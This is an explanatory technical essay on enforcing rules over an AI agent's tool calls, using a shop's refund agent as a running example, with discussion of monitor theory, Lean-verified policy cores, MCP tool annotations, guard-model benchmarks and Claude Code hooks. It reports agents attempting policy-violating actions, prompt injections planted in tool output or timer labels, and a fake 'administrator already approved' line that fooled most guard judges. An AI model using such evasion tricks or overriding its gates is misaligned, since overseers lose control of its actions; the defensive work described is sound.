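People are more likely to reject a request when it gives them something to think about. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. A refund request that includes the order, the amount and the customer's complaint is more like a plan than like one in a long series of shell commands.

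The number of requests matters as much as their content. If the shop required approval for every refund and every email, its supervisors would soon approve them by habit, and a 240-dollar refund would get no more attention than a 5-dollar one. Users also find ways around frequent prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules to allow some shell commands without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. The shop should have software refuse actions that are always wrong and allow those that are easy to reverse, so that supervisors see only the few refunds that need their judgment. It can also track how often they reject requests. If they approve hundreds of refunds in a row, either the limit is too low or nobody is reading the requests. An occasional test request that they ought to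 reject would show whether they are reading them.

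## Deciding which rules a hook can enforce

The 100-dollar rule applies to one refund at a time. The shop will probably also want rules about what an agent does over a whole conversation or a whole day, and some of these are beyond any hook, however well somebody writes it. Suppose the shop would like five rules:

1. No refund above 100 dollars goes out without a supervisor's approval.
2. A customer receives at most 500 dollars in refunds per day.
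3. Once the agent has read a customer's file, it emails only that customer and the shop's staff.
4. Every refund eventually appears in the refund log.
5. The agent does only what the customer meant.

### Safety properties

To compare these rules, treat a run as the sequence of tool calls that take effect, and a rule as the set $P$ of sequences that the shop permits. Sequences may be infinite, because nothing fixes in advance how long an agent works. A rule is a safety property if every forbidden sequence has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. In symbols, for every sequence $x$,

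$$x \notin P \;\Longrightarrow\; \exists n\ \forall y:\ x_{\le n}\,y \notin P$$

where $x_{\le n}$ is the first $n$ calls of $x$, and $y$ is any sequence of calls that might follow them.

The daily limit is a safety property. If the agent refunds 520 dollars on Tuesday, nothing it does on Wednesday changes Tuesday's total. The logging rule is a liveness property, which means it requires something to happen eventually. The agent could still log any unlogged refund later, so no record of the run so far can prove a violation.

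*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that receive each step a program is about to take and can only respond by terminating the program. Such a monitor evaluates each run without information about the program's other possible runs. Since the program may end at any moment, the monitor can't allow a forbidden beginning in the hope that later steps will make up for it. It must also reject a forbidden run after finitely many steps. Schneider showed that every rule enforceable under these constraints is a safety property.

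A hook can't enforce every safety property. "Nobody waits more than an hour for an answer" is a safety property, but time keeps passing when a monitor stops the agent, so the monitor can't prevent a violation even if it detects one coming.

A monitor for a strict rule also enforces any looser one. At the extreme, a hook that refuses every call satisfies all the safety properties the shop could write. Several of Schneider's monitors running together enforce all their rules, so the shop can write a small hook for each rule. Hooks that rewrite calls can break this, as `fill_amount` did when it changed an amount that another layer had already checked.

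### Refusing, holding and rewriting

Instead of ending a run, a hook can return a refusal so that the model can try something else. Schneider considered monitors that notify a program of a violation for the same purpose, and found that this option doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable rules.

A hook that can hold calls might be able to enforce some rules that are not safety properties. In 2005 Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker published a model called the edit automaton, a monitor that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. Take the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment, which is not a safety property. An edit automaton suppresses each payment, stores it, and releases it when the confirmation arrives. If no confirmation comes, the payment never happens, so every sequence of actions that takes effect satisfies the rule.

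In edit-automaton terms, a refusal suppresses a call, a hold suppresses it and may insert it later, and a rewrite suppresses one call and inserts another. But the edit automaton's power depends on the program continuing while a held call waits. Ligatti and Reddy (2010) point out that the model doesn't include the results of actions, so it can't represent even a program that reads an input and prints it. They propose a monitor that must respond to each action, by returning a result or passing an action on, before the program can take its next one. This monitor can still ask a user to confirm a shutdown before allowing it. They place its power between that of Schneider's monitors and that of edit automata.

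Tool calls are closer to this second model, because the agent usually needs a call's result before it can continue. If a hook held every refund until the agent wrote the log entry, but the agent needed the refund's identifier to write that entry, neither would happen. KAIROS is closer to an edit automaton, because its stand-in replies let an agent continue while an effect is pending.

### What holds for irreversible tool calls

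In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) proves a version of Schneider's result for gates that decide on each tool call before it has an irreversible effect. The gate can allow the call, block it or substitute another. It bases this decision on the calls that have already taken effect, the proposed call, and the answers to a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an address is on a list. The theorem assumes those answers are always right.

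Ray requires a gate to be sound and transparent. A sound gate never lets a forbidden beginning of a run take effect, whatever the agent proposes. A transparent gate changes nothing if the agent's proposals all comply, which rules out a hook that refuses everything. A gate can meet both requirements exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to tell acceptable beginnings from unacceptable ones. It does this by tracking the run so far and refusing any call that would make the run unacceptable.

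The payment rule shows why a gate can't enforce anything more. If an agent pays and then confirms, the run complies, so a transparent gate must let the payment through. A run in which the agent never confirms is identical up to that point, so the gate lets that payment through too and can't take it back. Substituting other calls doesn't remove this limit, although a good substitute may be more useful to the agent than a refusal.

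The theorem treats a refusal as having no consequences, so it ignores delays and retries, which matter to a shop. It covers human approval only if the reviewer's decisions always respect the rule, and Ray proves nothing about supervisors who make mistakes.

### The five rules

| Rule | What the hook must store or look up | Can it decide before the call runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval above 100 dollars | The amount, and any approval for this refund | Yes |
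| Daily total | A running total for each customer and day, and a trusted date | Yes, if it checks and updates the total in one step |
| Emails after reading a file | Whether anyone in the run has read the file, and the permitted addresses | Yes |
| Every refund eventually logged | Nothing it could store would be enough | No, but it can enforce a stricter rule |
| Only what the customer meant | The customer's intention | Only by estimating it |

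A hook can enforce the approval rule without a record of earlier calls, unless the shop also wants to stop an agent from splitting a refund into smaller ones. In that case, the hook needs a running refund total for each order, kept between calls.

Ray's running example includes almost the same daily limit, applied to money transfers. The gate keeps one counter for each pair of recipient and day. Each day gets a new counter, so no counter ever has to be decreased or reset. The date must come from a clock the shop trusts, because if it were an argument in the model's call, the agent could count Tuesday's refund against Wednesday's limit.

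For the email rule, one bit of memory is enough. Schneider's first example is a monitor with two states that forbids sending messages after reading a file, and the shop's version, with an extra tool for reading customer files, is hardly longer:

```python
def check_email(run, call):
    if call["name"] == "read_customer_file":
        run.file_read = True
    elif call["name"] == "send_email" and run.file_read:
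        if call["args"]["to"] not in run.allowed_addresses:
            return "Not run: this address is not allowed after a file read."
    return None
```

If a sub-agent reads the file and reports back, the main agent has the contents too, so both agents' hooks must share `run`. Schneider also warns that such a monitor captures the informal rule only if its definition of sending includes every way to send. An agent with `run_shell` can send in several ways without calling `send_email`.

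The rule is also blunter than the shop's actual goal, which is to keep the file's contents from leaking. Whether an email leaks something depends partly on what the agent would have written if the file had been different. Answering that requires comparing several possible runs, so the goal can't be expressed as a set of individual runs that are allowed. A hook can only enforce something stricter, and this rule stops the agent from sending a supplier even a harmless question once it has read a file.

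The same approach works for the logging rule. "No refund takes effect before its log entry exists" is a safety property, and any run that satisfies it also satisfies the original rule. The hook can write a "pending" entry itself, refuse the refund if the write fails, and update the entry after the tool returns. If the server crashes in between, the shop can use the pending entry to identify which payment to look up with its provider.

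This makes the hook responsible for the logging, which may explain an apparent conflict in the literature. Reddy (2009) found in *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* that monitors that return results can enforce some liveness properties. In Ligatti and Reddy's later account, a rule may require the monitor itself to act, for example by passing on a filtered list of files after receiving the full one. A monitor can guarantee that it will take such a step, but not what the agent will do next.

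### Judging what the customer meant

No database contains the customer's intention, so a hook for the fifth rule has to estimate it, usually by asking another language model. Ray's theorem about perfect answers no longer applies, and the hook has to trade off missing bad calls against blocking good ones. For any fixed information about a call, some decision rule gives the best available trade-off. No combination of judges working from the same information can do better, so improving on that rule requires different information.

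Ray tested 23 models and guard systems as judges by having them rate 132 instructions from AgentDojo, of which 97 were ordinary user tasks and 35 were attackers' goals. Ray then set each judge's threshold by a statistical method that keeps the expected share of missed attacks below a target, provided that future attacks resemble the sample. To meet a 5 percent target, every judge had to block every instruction, which reflects the small number of attack examples more than the quality of the judges. With a 10 percent target, Gemma-2-9B missed about 1 percent of attacks but blocked 78 percent of the ordinary tasks. The judges received the instructions without any surrounding conversation, so these figures probably understate what a hook with more context could do.

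In another of Ray's tests, a judge rated each tool call twice. The text was identical, but the instruction came from the user in one version and from untrusted tool output in the other. A model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorized version a higher risk score in 116 of 123 pairs. A model with 3 billion did so in 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the rest. These results suggest that the shop should tell its judge which text the customer wrote, and test whether the judge uses that information.

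An attacker can also address the judge directly. When Ray inserted a short statement that an administrator had already approved the action, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. Even without such tricks, repeated attempts make a miss more likely. If a judge misses 5 percent of bad calls, independently each time, an agent that makes ten bad attempts has about a 40 percent chance of getting at least one through ($1 - 0.95^{10}$).

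Ray tested two gates in live runs of an agent that faced planted attacks. Without a gate, attacks succeeded in 45 of 949 runs. The stricter gate reduced this to 4 but blocked 78 percent of calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25 to 18 percent. The milder gate blocked 12 percent of calls and left 30 successful attacks, a drop from 45 that could be due to chance. In a separate paired comparison of 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the stricter gate and 5 succeeded only with it. Replaying old logs through a hook can't show how well it will work, because blocking a call changes what the agent tries next. Ray also proves this mathematically.

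The shop can avoid some of this guesswork by asking the customer directly. If the customer clicks a button marked "Refund order A-1042, 80 dollars", the application can store that choice and the hook can compare the tool call with it. The check is then an ordinary lookup, and where the money goes no longer depends on how the agent interprets the conversation.

### Two refunds at once

Ray's theorem takes calls one at a time, but frameworks often run them in parallel. Suppose a customer has already received 350 dollars today and asks about two broken items from different orders. The model requests two refunds of 100 dollars in one turn. Neither needs a supervisor, and the hook compares each with the daily limit of 500:

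| Step | Refund for order A-1042 | Refund for order B-2210 | Stored total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 350 | | 350 |
| 2 | | Reads 350 | 350 |
| 3 | Allows, since 450 is within 500 | | 350 |
| 4 | | Allows, since 450 is within 500 | 350 |
| 5 | Pays 100 and stores 450 | | 450 |
| 6 | | Pays 100 and stores 450 | 450 |

The customer has received 550 dollars, and the stored total is 100 too low, so another 50 dollars would go through. The order lock in the earlier `pay_refund` function doesn't prevent this because the refunds are for different orders. Running a turn's calls in sequence doesn't fully prevent it either, since the customer may have two chat windows open.

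The hook has to check the total and reserve the amount in a single step that no other refund can interrupt. A database can do this with one conditional update:

```python
def reserve(customer_id, amount_usd):
    if amount_usd <= 0:
        return False
    row = {"customer": customer_id, "day": shop_clock.today(),
           "amount": amount_usd}
    with db:
        db.execute("""INSERT INTO refund_totals (customer, day, usd)
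                      VALUES (:customer, :day, 0)
                      ON CONFLICT DO NOTHING""", row)
        result = db.execute("""UPDATE refund_totals
                      SET usd = usd + :amount
                      WHERE customer = :customer AND day = :day
                        AND usd + :amount <= 500""", row)
    return result.rowcount == 1
```

The table needs a unique key on customer and day. Whichever refund arrives first raises the total to 450. The other would raise it to 550, which is above the limit, so its update changes no row and the hook refuses the call. Without the test for positive amounts, a "refund" of minus 400 dollars would lower the total and allow more refunds.

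The reservation must be saved durably before the payment starts, or a crash could erase it after the money has been sent. It should come after every other check, so that a refund refused for another reason doesn't use up the customer's allowance. Layers that run again when an agent resumes would reserve the amount twice, so the shop should store the refund's idempotency key with each reservation and ignore repeats.

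If the payment fails, the shop can safely release the reservation only when the provider confirms that it paid nothing. After a timeout, the payment may have gone through, so releasing the reservation would reopen the gap.

### Agenra's verified core

Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, describe a policy language and monitor built around permissions that run out. Before the agent starts, the application installs a contract listing the effects the task may have, on which resources, with what arguments and how many times. There are two such lists, one for the user's permissions and one for the application's own ceiling, and every effect needs a place on both. The decisions come from a compiled core written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about programs. A call goes through these steps:

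1. Python code passes the call to the Lean core, which retrieves the stored values that the call refers to.
2. For each effect, the core searches each list in order for the first matching permission with quota left and tentatively reserves one unit.
3. If either list has no such permission, the core drops all the reservations and refuses the call.
4. The core checks the rules about data and earlier calls, and any approval the call needs.
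5. If everything passes, it makes the charges permanent and marks the approval as used. Only then does Python run the tool.

A failed tool call still counts toward the agent's limit, so the agent can't use errors to gain extra attempts. Each approval covers one exact call and works only once, so even identical text needs a new approval if it is recomputed.

Agenra's data rules are a more fine-grained version of the email rule. Every stored value has a sensitivity label, and a value made from several others takes their highest label. In the main example, an agent may send a private report to a colleague only after a trusted tool has removed the confidential fields. The agent can read the report and still send something public, because the monitor tracks each value rather than whether a read took place. This requires the agent to pass stored values by identifier. The shop's agent writes its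 emails in its own words, so it would presumably need a different design to benefit.

The Lean proofs cover important parts of the monitor, including how it allocates quota. They also show that it uses up an approval before the tool runs and traces an argument's origin correctly. Shivakumar and colleagues list what must still be trusted, including the Python code that translates policies and starts tools, the Lean compiler, the labels on data sources, and each tool's declaration of its own effects. In one test, a batch tool declared fewer deletions than it performed, and the monitor let the extra deletion through. The boundary also doesn't protect against an agent that can run arbitrary Python in the same process.

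Someone also has to write the right policy. Agenra's original policy for the report let the agent send any public text to the colleague, not just the cleaned report. When Shivakumar and colleagues replayed calls captured from agent trials, this policy allowed five that their hand-written guard refused. A rule about the text's origin fixed the problem. The two guards had otherwise performed alike in those trials. Fixed attacks led an unguarded Qwen model to send the raw report in 15 of 20 runs, and in none with either guard.

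Agenra would handle a limit such as "one refund of at most 100 dollars on this order" for the shop. It would not handle the daily total, because its quotas count effects and don't add up dollars or reset at midnight. Its proofs also assume one call at a time. Within one running instance, a lock enforces this by holding back the next call until the monitor has processed the current tool's result. The lock doesn't extend across instances, so a shop with several servers would still need something like the shared database counter.

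### Checking a change to the rules

Quotas make policies hard to edit because harmless-looking changes can break them. In an example adapted from Shivakumar and colleagues, the first permission in a list allows one refund for a water filter and the second allows one for a coffee machine. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either item. If the agent now refunds the machine first, it uses up the widened permission and can't refund the filter. The agent can also refund the machine twice.

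Agenra can check a policy change before anyone installs it by looking for a proof that the new policy still allows every sequence of calls the old one allowed. On 51 changes that Shivakumar and colleagues wrote, it certified all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that broke one. A certificate doesn't establish that the new policy is safe. For example, raising the email quota from one to two preserves every old sequence but also permits a second email. Real changes may be messier than these 51, although Agenra certified a real change that raised a message quota from five to ten in an open-source app builder.

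A simpler check is whether a rule can ever refuse a call, since one that can't is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no program can answer this for every rule set if the rule language has two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero. Two such counters can simulate any computer program, so answering the question would mean deciding whether an arbitrary program ever halts. A program can answer it in principle if counters only go up, rules compare them only with fixed numbers, and each customer's counters stay separate. The daily total and the email rule both meet these conditions.

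Releasing a reservation after a failed payment lowers the daily total, which takes it outside the class that Ray showed to be analyzable. The hook can still enforce the limit at run time. If the shop also wants automatic analysis of its rules, it can keep counting failed refunds toward the daily total, as Agenra does with its quotas, and have a supervisor help the few customers who reach the limit.

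## Putting the approval logic for many tools in one place

Few of the shop's rules involve only one tool. The refund limit applies to both `issue_refund` and `run_shell`, which can also reach the payment provider. The email rule depends on whether a different tool has read a customer's file. A developer can write each rule once, in a hook that runs before every tool call, or repeat it in the code of every tool it applies to.

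### A central check or a check in each tool

Approval logic is easier to read and change when it is in one central hook. If the shop raises its limit to 150 dollars, a developer edits one file, and an auditor can check the limit in the same file. If three tools each contain a copy of the limit, somebody will eventually update only two of the copies.

Restricting tools one by one also leaves open other ways to do the same thing. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) reports that blocking direct file deletion achieved little while the shell could still delete files. The agent's developers concluded that they had to design the policy for the whole set of tools. They added three controls for the shell: a switch that blocks it entirely, a configurable list of blocked commands, and a mode in which a person confirms every command.

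A central hook can also cover tools added later, but only if it doesn't let tools it has no rule for proceed by default. The tea-order check that Apple puts in `onToolCall` runs before every tool call but lets all other tools proceed. If a colleague adds a tool that orders cups, the callback has no rule for it and lets the agent spend the money.

A check inside the tool has better information and also covers the shop's web form. The tool can decide and pay within one database transaction, so nothing changes in between. The Model Context Protocol requires servers to validate all inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls, so a properly built remote tool already has some checks.

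*ToolRosella* (2026), which describes a system that turns scientific code repositories into tools for agents, treats the two kinds of check as complementary. Wrappers validate inputs and control how a tool works internally, but an agent may still call a well-wrapped tool at the wrong moment, so a separate control has to decide whether a particular call should happen.

### What the central hook receives

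Before dispatch, a central hook might receive these two calls:

```json
{ "name": "issue_refund",
  "input": { "order_id": "A-1042", "amount_usd": 240 } }

{ "name": "run_shell",
  "input": { "command": "python3 close_tickets.py" } }
```

The refund call doesn't include the customer, the price of the order or any earlier refunds. The hook can look these up if it has access to the order database and code to interpret order data. Each tool covered this way adds more of the shop's business logic to the hook, which makes it harder to meet Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small enough to analyze.

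The shell call reveals even less. The script might close some support tickets or refund every open complaint. The hook could read the file, but the file may load other code or act on data it downloads when it runs.

Calls with tidy arguments can also be misleading. In an example from *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of coding agents, an agent can choose between two plausible tools, one that moves files within the permitted area and one that reclaims disk space by deleting a cache that other projects share. The benchmark detects the difference by recording what changed on disk after each call, which is too late for a hook that has to approve or block the call before it runs.

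Tool names are a weak basis for rules. The Model Context Protocol specification requires a tool's name to be unique only within its own server, so two servers may both offer `search`. Clients that combine servers should add a prefix to tool names, but not one based on the name a server gives itself, because another server may use the same name. A rule can also stop matching when the environment changes. Anthropic warns that on Windows without Git Bash, Claude Code has a PowerShell tool and no Bash tool, so a hook that matches only `Bash` never runs.

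### Labels, annotations and schemas

The simplest remedy is for the team to keep a list of known tools and use a hook that refuses any tool not on it. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. If a colleague registers a new tool or a server renames an old one, the agent can't use it until somebody adds it to the list.

The list can also record how risky each tool is. In *MCP Colors* (2025), Willison describes Tim Kellogg's proposal to mark every tool red or blue. Red tools expose the agent to text that an attacker may have written, and blue tools perform critical actions. The agent should avoid using both in the same session. Somebody has to label every tool and data source, which Kellogg calls "the chore".

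Applied strictly, this rule would forbid the shop's agent, because the agent reads untrusted text from customers from the start and refunding money is a critical action. A milder rule that requires a stricter check for blue tools once untrusted text has entered the conversation works better. The shop should keep the colors in its own list. Kellogg suggests storing them in a tool's metadata, which is fine for the shop's own servers, but an outside server could choose the colors of its own tools.

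MCP's annotations provide a standard vocabulary for such labels, in the form of four hints:

| Annotation | Meaning if true | Assumed if the server omits it |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may destroy something, not only add to it | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties or content | True |

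The defaults are the most cautious values, but it is easy to lose them in code. A Python hook that tests `annotations.get("destructiveHint")` treats a missing hint as false, when the default is true. There is also no hint for spending money. A refund adds a payment and deletes nothing, so a server's developer could honestly set `destructiveHint` to false for `issue_refund`.

The larger problem is still trust. During the original review, one of MCP's creators asked what a client could do with a hint it can't trust, according to a blog post by the protocol's maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. The maintainers recommend network controls or sandboxing for anything that needs a guarantee. They say that in practice most clients treat installing a server as a sign that the user trusts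 it.

The shop can copy annotations from its own servers into its list after somebody has read the code. For other servers, the guidance in the Model Context Protocol's schema is that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations. Honoring only the hints that make a check stricter seems mostly safe, because false hints couldn't loosen a check, but a server that labeled every tool destructive could swamp the supervisor with requests.

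Static labels also can't account for a tool's arguments. `run_shell` is harmless with `ls` and destructive with `rm`, but it has only one set of annotations. A Model Context Protocol interest group still lists as an open question whether annotations should be able to change between calls. A tool's risk also depends on the other tools in the session. A tool that searches emails becomes much riskier if the agent also reads strangers' messages and can send data out.

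In App Intents, a framework through which apps offer their actions to Siri, Apple labels the risk of actions instead of leaving this to the tool author. An action can adopt a schema, which is Apple's standard definition of a common action such as deleting photos. Apple assigns the risk information to the schema, so the app's developer can't declare a deletion harmless. When Siri chooses an action, the system combines this information with the device's current state. If the combined risk is high, the system asks the user for confirmation and doesn't run the action if the user declines.

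The presenters give the example of creating a timer, which can be risky even though it seems harmless, because the model writes the timer's text label. An attacker's hidden instruction could make the model put further instructions in the label, and these would enter a new conversation the next time the user asked for a list of timers. Whether the system asks for confirmation therefore depends on the context in which the model tries to create the timer. The shop's order notes could carry instructions from one conversation to another in the same way.

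### Adapters that translate calls into effects

Labels describe a tool in general. To judge a particular call, the hook can use an adapter, a small function that translates the call into a list of effects in a common vocabulary:

```python
def refund_effects(args):
    order = orders.get(args["order_id"])
    return [Effect("pay", to=order.customer_id, usd=args["amount_usd"])]

def shell_effects(args):
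    command = args["command"]
    if command in {"uptime", "df -h"}:
        return []
    refund = re.fullmatch(
        r"shop-refund --order ([A-Z]-[0-9]+) --usd ([0-9]+)", command)
    if refund:
        return refund_effects({"order_id": refund[1],
                               "amount_usd": int(refund[2])})
    return [Effect("unknown")]
```

Suppose the staff have a command-line program called `shop-refund`. A refund made through it now produces the same `pay` effect as a call to `issue_refund`, so one rule about payments covers both. The people who maintain a tool can write its adapter, and the policy's owner can write the rules without knowing each tool's arguments.

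The last line matters most because the hook would treat unrecognized commands as harmless if the adapter returned an empty list for them. An adapter can also be wrong about a tool it recognizes, as with the batch tool in Agenra's tests that declared fewer deletions than it performed.

### The same action as JSON, Python or a shell command

Some central hooks skip adapters and give the raw call to a guard, a language model that decides whether to block it. In *ToolRosetta*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested whether such guards give the same verdict when only the notation of a call changes. They took steps from AgentDojo and AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful user requests. A program rewrote each JSON call as a line of Python inside a code tool and as a command inside a shell tool. It then parsed every version back to confirm that the tool and arguments were unchanged.

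Guards sometimes change their verdict for no good reason, so the researchers also measured the effect of trivial edits, such as a trailing space. The table gives the results for the 868 harmless AgentDojo steps:

| Guard | Harmless calls blocked, as JSON | Change as a shell command |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | None |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | +2.5 points |
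| TS-Guard | 8% | +21.2 points |
| Safiron | 16% | +47.1 points |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +26.8 points |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +29.8 points |

Gemini and Claude are general-purpose models, and the other five are smaller models trained specifically to guard agents. Four of those five blocked far more harmless calls when the calls looked like shell commands. TS-Guard also caught 6.6 percentage points more of the unsafe calls, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on unsafe and harmless calls, still fell from 0.903 to 0.829 because of the false alarms. Writing the calls in Python raised its false alarm rate by only 5.3 points.

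ShieldAgent, AgentDoG and Safiron judge whole plans or histories and did poorly on single steps from the start, so their results are better evidence of instability than of how well they work in their intended role. StepGuard, which comes from the same group as TS-Guard, hardly changed. With only five specialized guards, Demirkiran and Ernstberger can't tell which property protects a guard from the problem.

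The researchers' remedy is an adapter, a parser of about forty lines that turns the Python or shell version back into the original JSON before the guard reads it. This restores the original verdict. The adapter works because the researchers' own program produced the commands in a fixed style. A script with loops and variables has no single JSON call to recover. A team whose agent works mainly through a shell should test its guard on real shell commands rather than rely on a published score for JSON calls.

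### Four gates on an airline benchmark

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) measured how putting a few fixed rules in front of an agent's tools affects its results. They used the airline tasks of τ²-Bench, on which Palumbo and colleagues had timed FORGE. The airline's tools accept almost any well-formed request. The cancellation tool, for instance, only requires that the reservation exist, although the written policy forbids many cancellations. In 78 percent of the tasks that an agent based on GPT-4o mini failed, it left the database in the wrong state and no tool reported an error.

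Each gate is a Python function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and the current database, and either allows or rejects the call. The gates write nothing and use no model. They run in order, and the first rejection ends the sequence and gives the agent a reason. If a gate crashes, the call proceeds. The suite had four of them:

- `cancellation_eligibility` applies the policy on fares, timing, insurance and flights already taken.
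- `baggage_allowance` rejects baggage changes that misprice free bags or remove bags against the rules.
- `passenger_count` rejects any change to the number of passengers.
- `must_read_before_write` rejects changes to a record that the agent hasn't read in the session.

| Agent | Tasks completed without gates | With gates | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 5 runs of each task | 74 of 250 (29.6%) | 105 of 250 (42.0%) | 12.4 (4.0 to 21.2) |
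| GPT-4o mini, 15 new runs of each task | 231 of 750 (30.8%) | 323 of 750 (43.1%) | 12.3 (4.1 to 21.3) |
| GPT-5.2, 5 runs of each task | 153 of 250 (61.2%) | 179 of 250 (71.6%) | 10.4 (0.4 to 20.8) |

The gain with GPT-4o mini is unlikely to be luck, since it was replicated. But the replication reused the original 50 tasks, which the researchers had also used to choose their gates, so the gain on new tasks could be smaller. Nobody has replicated the GPT-5.2 result, and its interval nearly reaches zero. Still, the gates rejected at least one call in 43 of the 250 GPT-5.2 runs, so the stronger model also attempted changes that the gates treated as forbidden.

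A gate can only help if it rejects something. In the first experiment, at least one gate fired on 26 of the 50 tasks. Success on those tasks rose from 18 to 43 of 130 runs, or 19.2 points. On the other 24 tasks it rose from 56 to 62 of 120 runs, or 5.0 points. Weighting each gain by its share of the tasks gives the total:

$$0.52 \times 19.2 + 0.48 \times 5.0 \approx 10.0 + 2.4 = 12.4$$

The 2.4 points come from tasks on which no gate intervened, and the interval for those tasks includes zero, so they are probably due to chance. That leaves about 10 points attributable to the gates. For GPT-5.2, the same calculation gives 12.0 points from tasks with rejections and minus 1.6 from the rest.

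By the same calculation, if another team's gates fired in only 5 percent of conversations and had the same effect in those conversations, its overall success rate would rise by about one percentage point. But the gain was 30 points on eight tasks that the researchers had picked because agents often broke the rules on them.

Two thirds of the runs in which gates fired still failed. On one task, the agent kept repeating rejected calls and never finished. On another, the customer gave false information to get a cancellation. The agents handled all 16 runs of that task correctly with the gates and at most one without them, because the gate checked the database instead of relying on the customer's story.

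The gates differed greatly in precision, which Reddy and colleagues measured as the share of a gate's rejected calls that the reference solution for the task also avoids. `cancellation_eligibility` rejected 161 calls with 100 percent precision. `baggage_allowance` rejected 42 calls with 5 percent precision, because 40 of them were changes that the reference solution makes. Its code was just as deterministic, but it encoded the rule badly. In a test of five candidate gates, removing the cancellation gate lowered the success rate by 2 points, while removing any one of the others raised it by 3 to 6, so a smaller suite might have done better. Precision doesn't account for violations that a gate missed.

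The gates did not help where the tools already checked requests themselves. In τ²-Bench's retail tasks, the tools raise an error when a request breaks the rules, and adding gates lowered the number of successful runs from 40 to 37 out of 64, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the drop came from a bug that made one gate block corrected requests the tool would have accepted. On a second benchmark, a gate that only checked calls against the tools' schemas never fired in 200 tasks.

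The experiment therefore shows the value of adding a missing check more than of centralizing it. The cancellation rule would presumably have worked just as well inside the cancellation tool. A central gate makes most sense when the team can't change the tool, or when several tools share the rule. The experiment also didn't test whether forcefully repeating the rules in the prompt would have helped as much.

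### Rules, models and people as deciders

A fixed rule suits any check that needs only a database lookup, such as whether an order qualifies for a refund. It gives the same result every time, whatever the customer has told the agent, but it can't detect whether an email promises something the shop hasn't agreed to.

A model can judge such an email, but its error rate depends on the kind of threat. On AgentDojo, where the danger comes from instructions planted in earlier tool output, Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that Gemini 3.8 Flash blocked 98 percent of unsafe calls and 1 percent of harmless ones. On AgentHarm, where the user asks for something harmful, it blocked 83 percent of unsafe calls and 17 percent of harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 5 blocked slightly more unsafe calls on both benchmarks, but it also blocked 8 percent of harmless calls on AgentDojo and 28 percent on AgentHarm. These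 guards received the request and the history, while the judges in Ray's tests received only isolated instructions.

Because bad emails are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can block more good emails than bad ones. If 5 of the shop's 1,000 emails a day are bad, a judge that wrongly blocks 8 percent of the good ones stops about 80 good emails to catch at most 5 bad ones. At 1 percent, it still stops about 10 good emails. The shop should therefore let the judge hold an email for review, but not refuse it.

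The judge's verdict can also depend on what text it sees, including the explanation an agent often writes before making a call. Without the explanation, Claude Sonnet 5 blocked fewer harmless calls on AgentDojo, apparently because the explanations repeated the attacker's planted instructions, but Llama 4 Maverick blocked more of them. Gemini caught fewer of AgentHarm's unsafe calls when it saw neither the explanation nor the user's request, but it didn't need the explanation when it had the request. The shop should always give its judge the customer's own words, since an agent that follows an attacker's instructions can also write a misleading explanation.

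Claude Code can run a model as a hook. A prompt hook asks a Claude model for a single decision. An agent hook, which Anthropic calls experimental, starts a sub-agent that can read and search files before it decides. The sub-agent could open `close_tickets.py` before `run_shell` executes the script, which a rule that checks only the command can't do.

A person can weigh circumstances that a rule or a model has no information about, such as a promise the shop made by phone. But people stop reading approval requests when they are frequent and mostly harmless, so only a few calls should reach the supervisor.

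### When several checks disagree

Suppose one hook allows every call to the shop's own server, to spare staff needless prompts, while the refund hook requires approval for refunds above 100 dollars. For a 240-dollar refund, the first hook returns `allow` and the second returns `ask`. In Claude Code, the order of precedence from highest to lowest is `deny`, `defer`, `ask`, `allow`, so the user gets a prompt. In a framework that applies the first decision it receives, such as TanStack's, the result would depend on the order of the hooks.

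When the strictest verdict wins, adding another check can never cancel an existing refusal. Apple applies the same principle to actions that Siri can perform on a locked device. Each schema has a minimum authentication policy. An app's developer can make it stricter, but trying to weaken it produces a build error.

The ranking applies only to verdicts that the framework accepts. Claude Code accepts `defer` only in non-interactive runs, and only if the model made a single tool call in that turn. If the model calls the refund and email tools in the same turn, Claude Code ignores `defer`, and the refund goes through the normal permission flow. The hook can't prevent this, because its input describes only the refund. A shop that uses `defer` should also have a permission rule that requires approval for `issue_refund`.

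Claude Code's `PermissionRequest` hooks run when a call is about to need a person's permission. If the application has its own approval callback, the hooks and the callback run at the same time, and the first decision takes effect. A hook's `deny` can therefore come too late to block a call, so refusals that must hold belong in `PreToolUse`.

Rewriting a tool call's input causes a different kind of conflict. Suppose the refund hook approves a 95-dollar refund while another hook adds 12 dollars for return shipping. Claude Code runs the two in parallel, so the refund hook presumably checks 95 dollars, and the tool then pays 107 without a supervisor's approval. Ranking the verdicts doesn't help, because both hooks worked correctly and neither flagged the call.

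Anthropic deals with a version of this problem in Claude Code's auto mode, where a server reviews the call that Claude wrote. If a hook then changes the arguments without returning a decision, Claude Code can deny the changed call because the server never reviewed it. Claude may then issue the changed call itself so that the server reviews it. If Claude repeats the changed arguments exactly, the hook runs again and can still deny the call, but Claude Code drops any further changes, so only the arguments the server reviewed can run.

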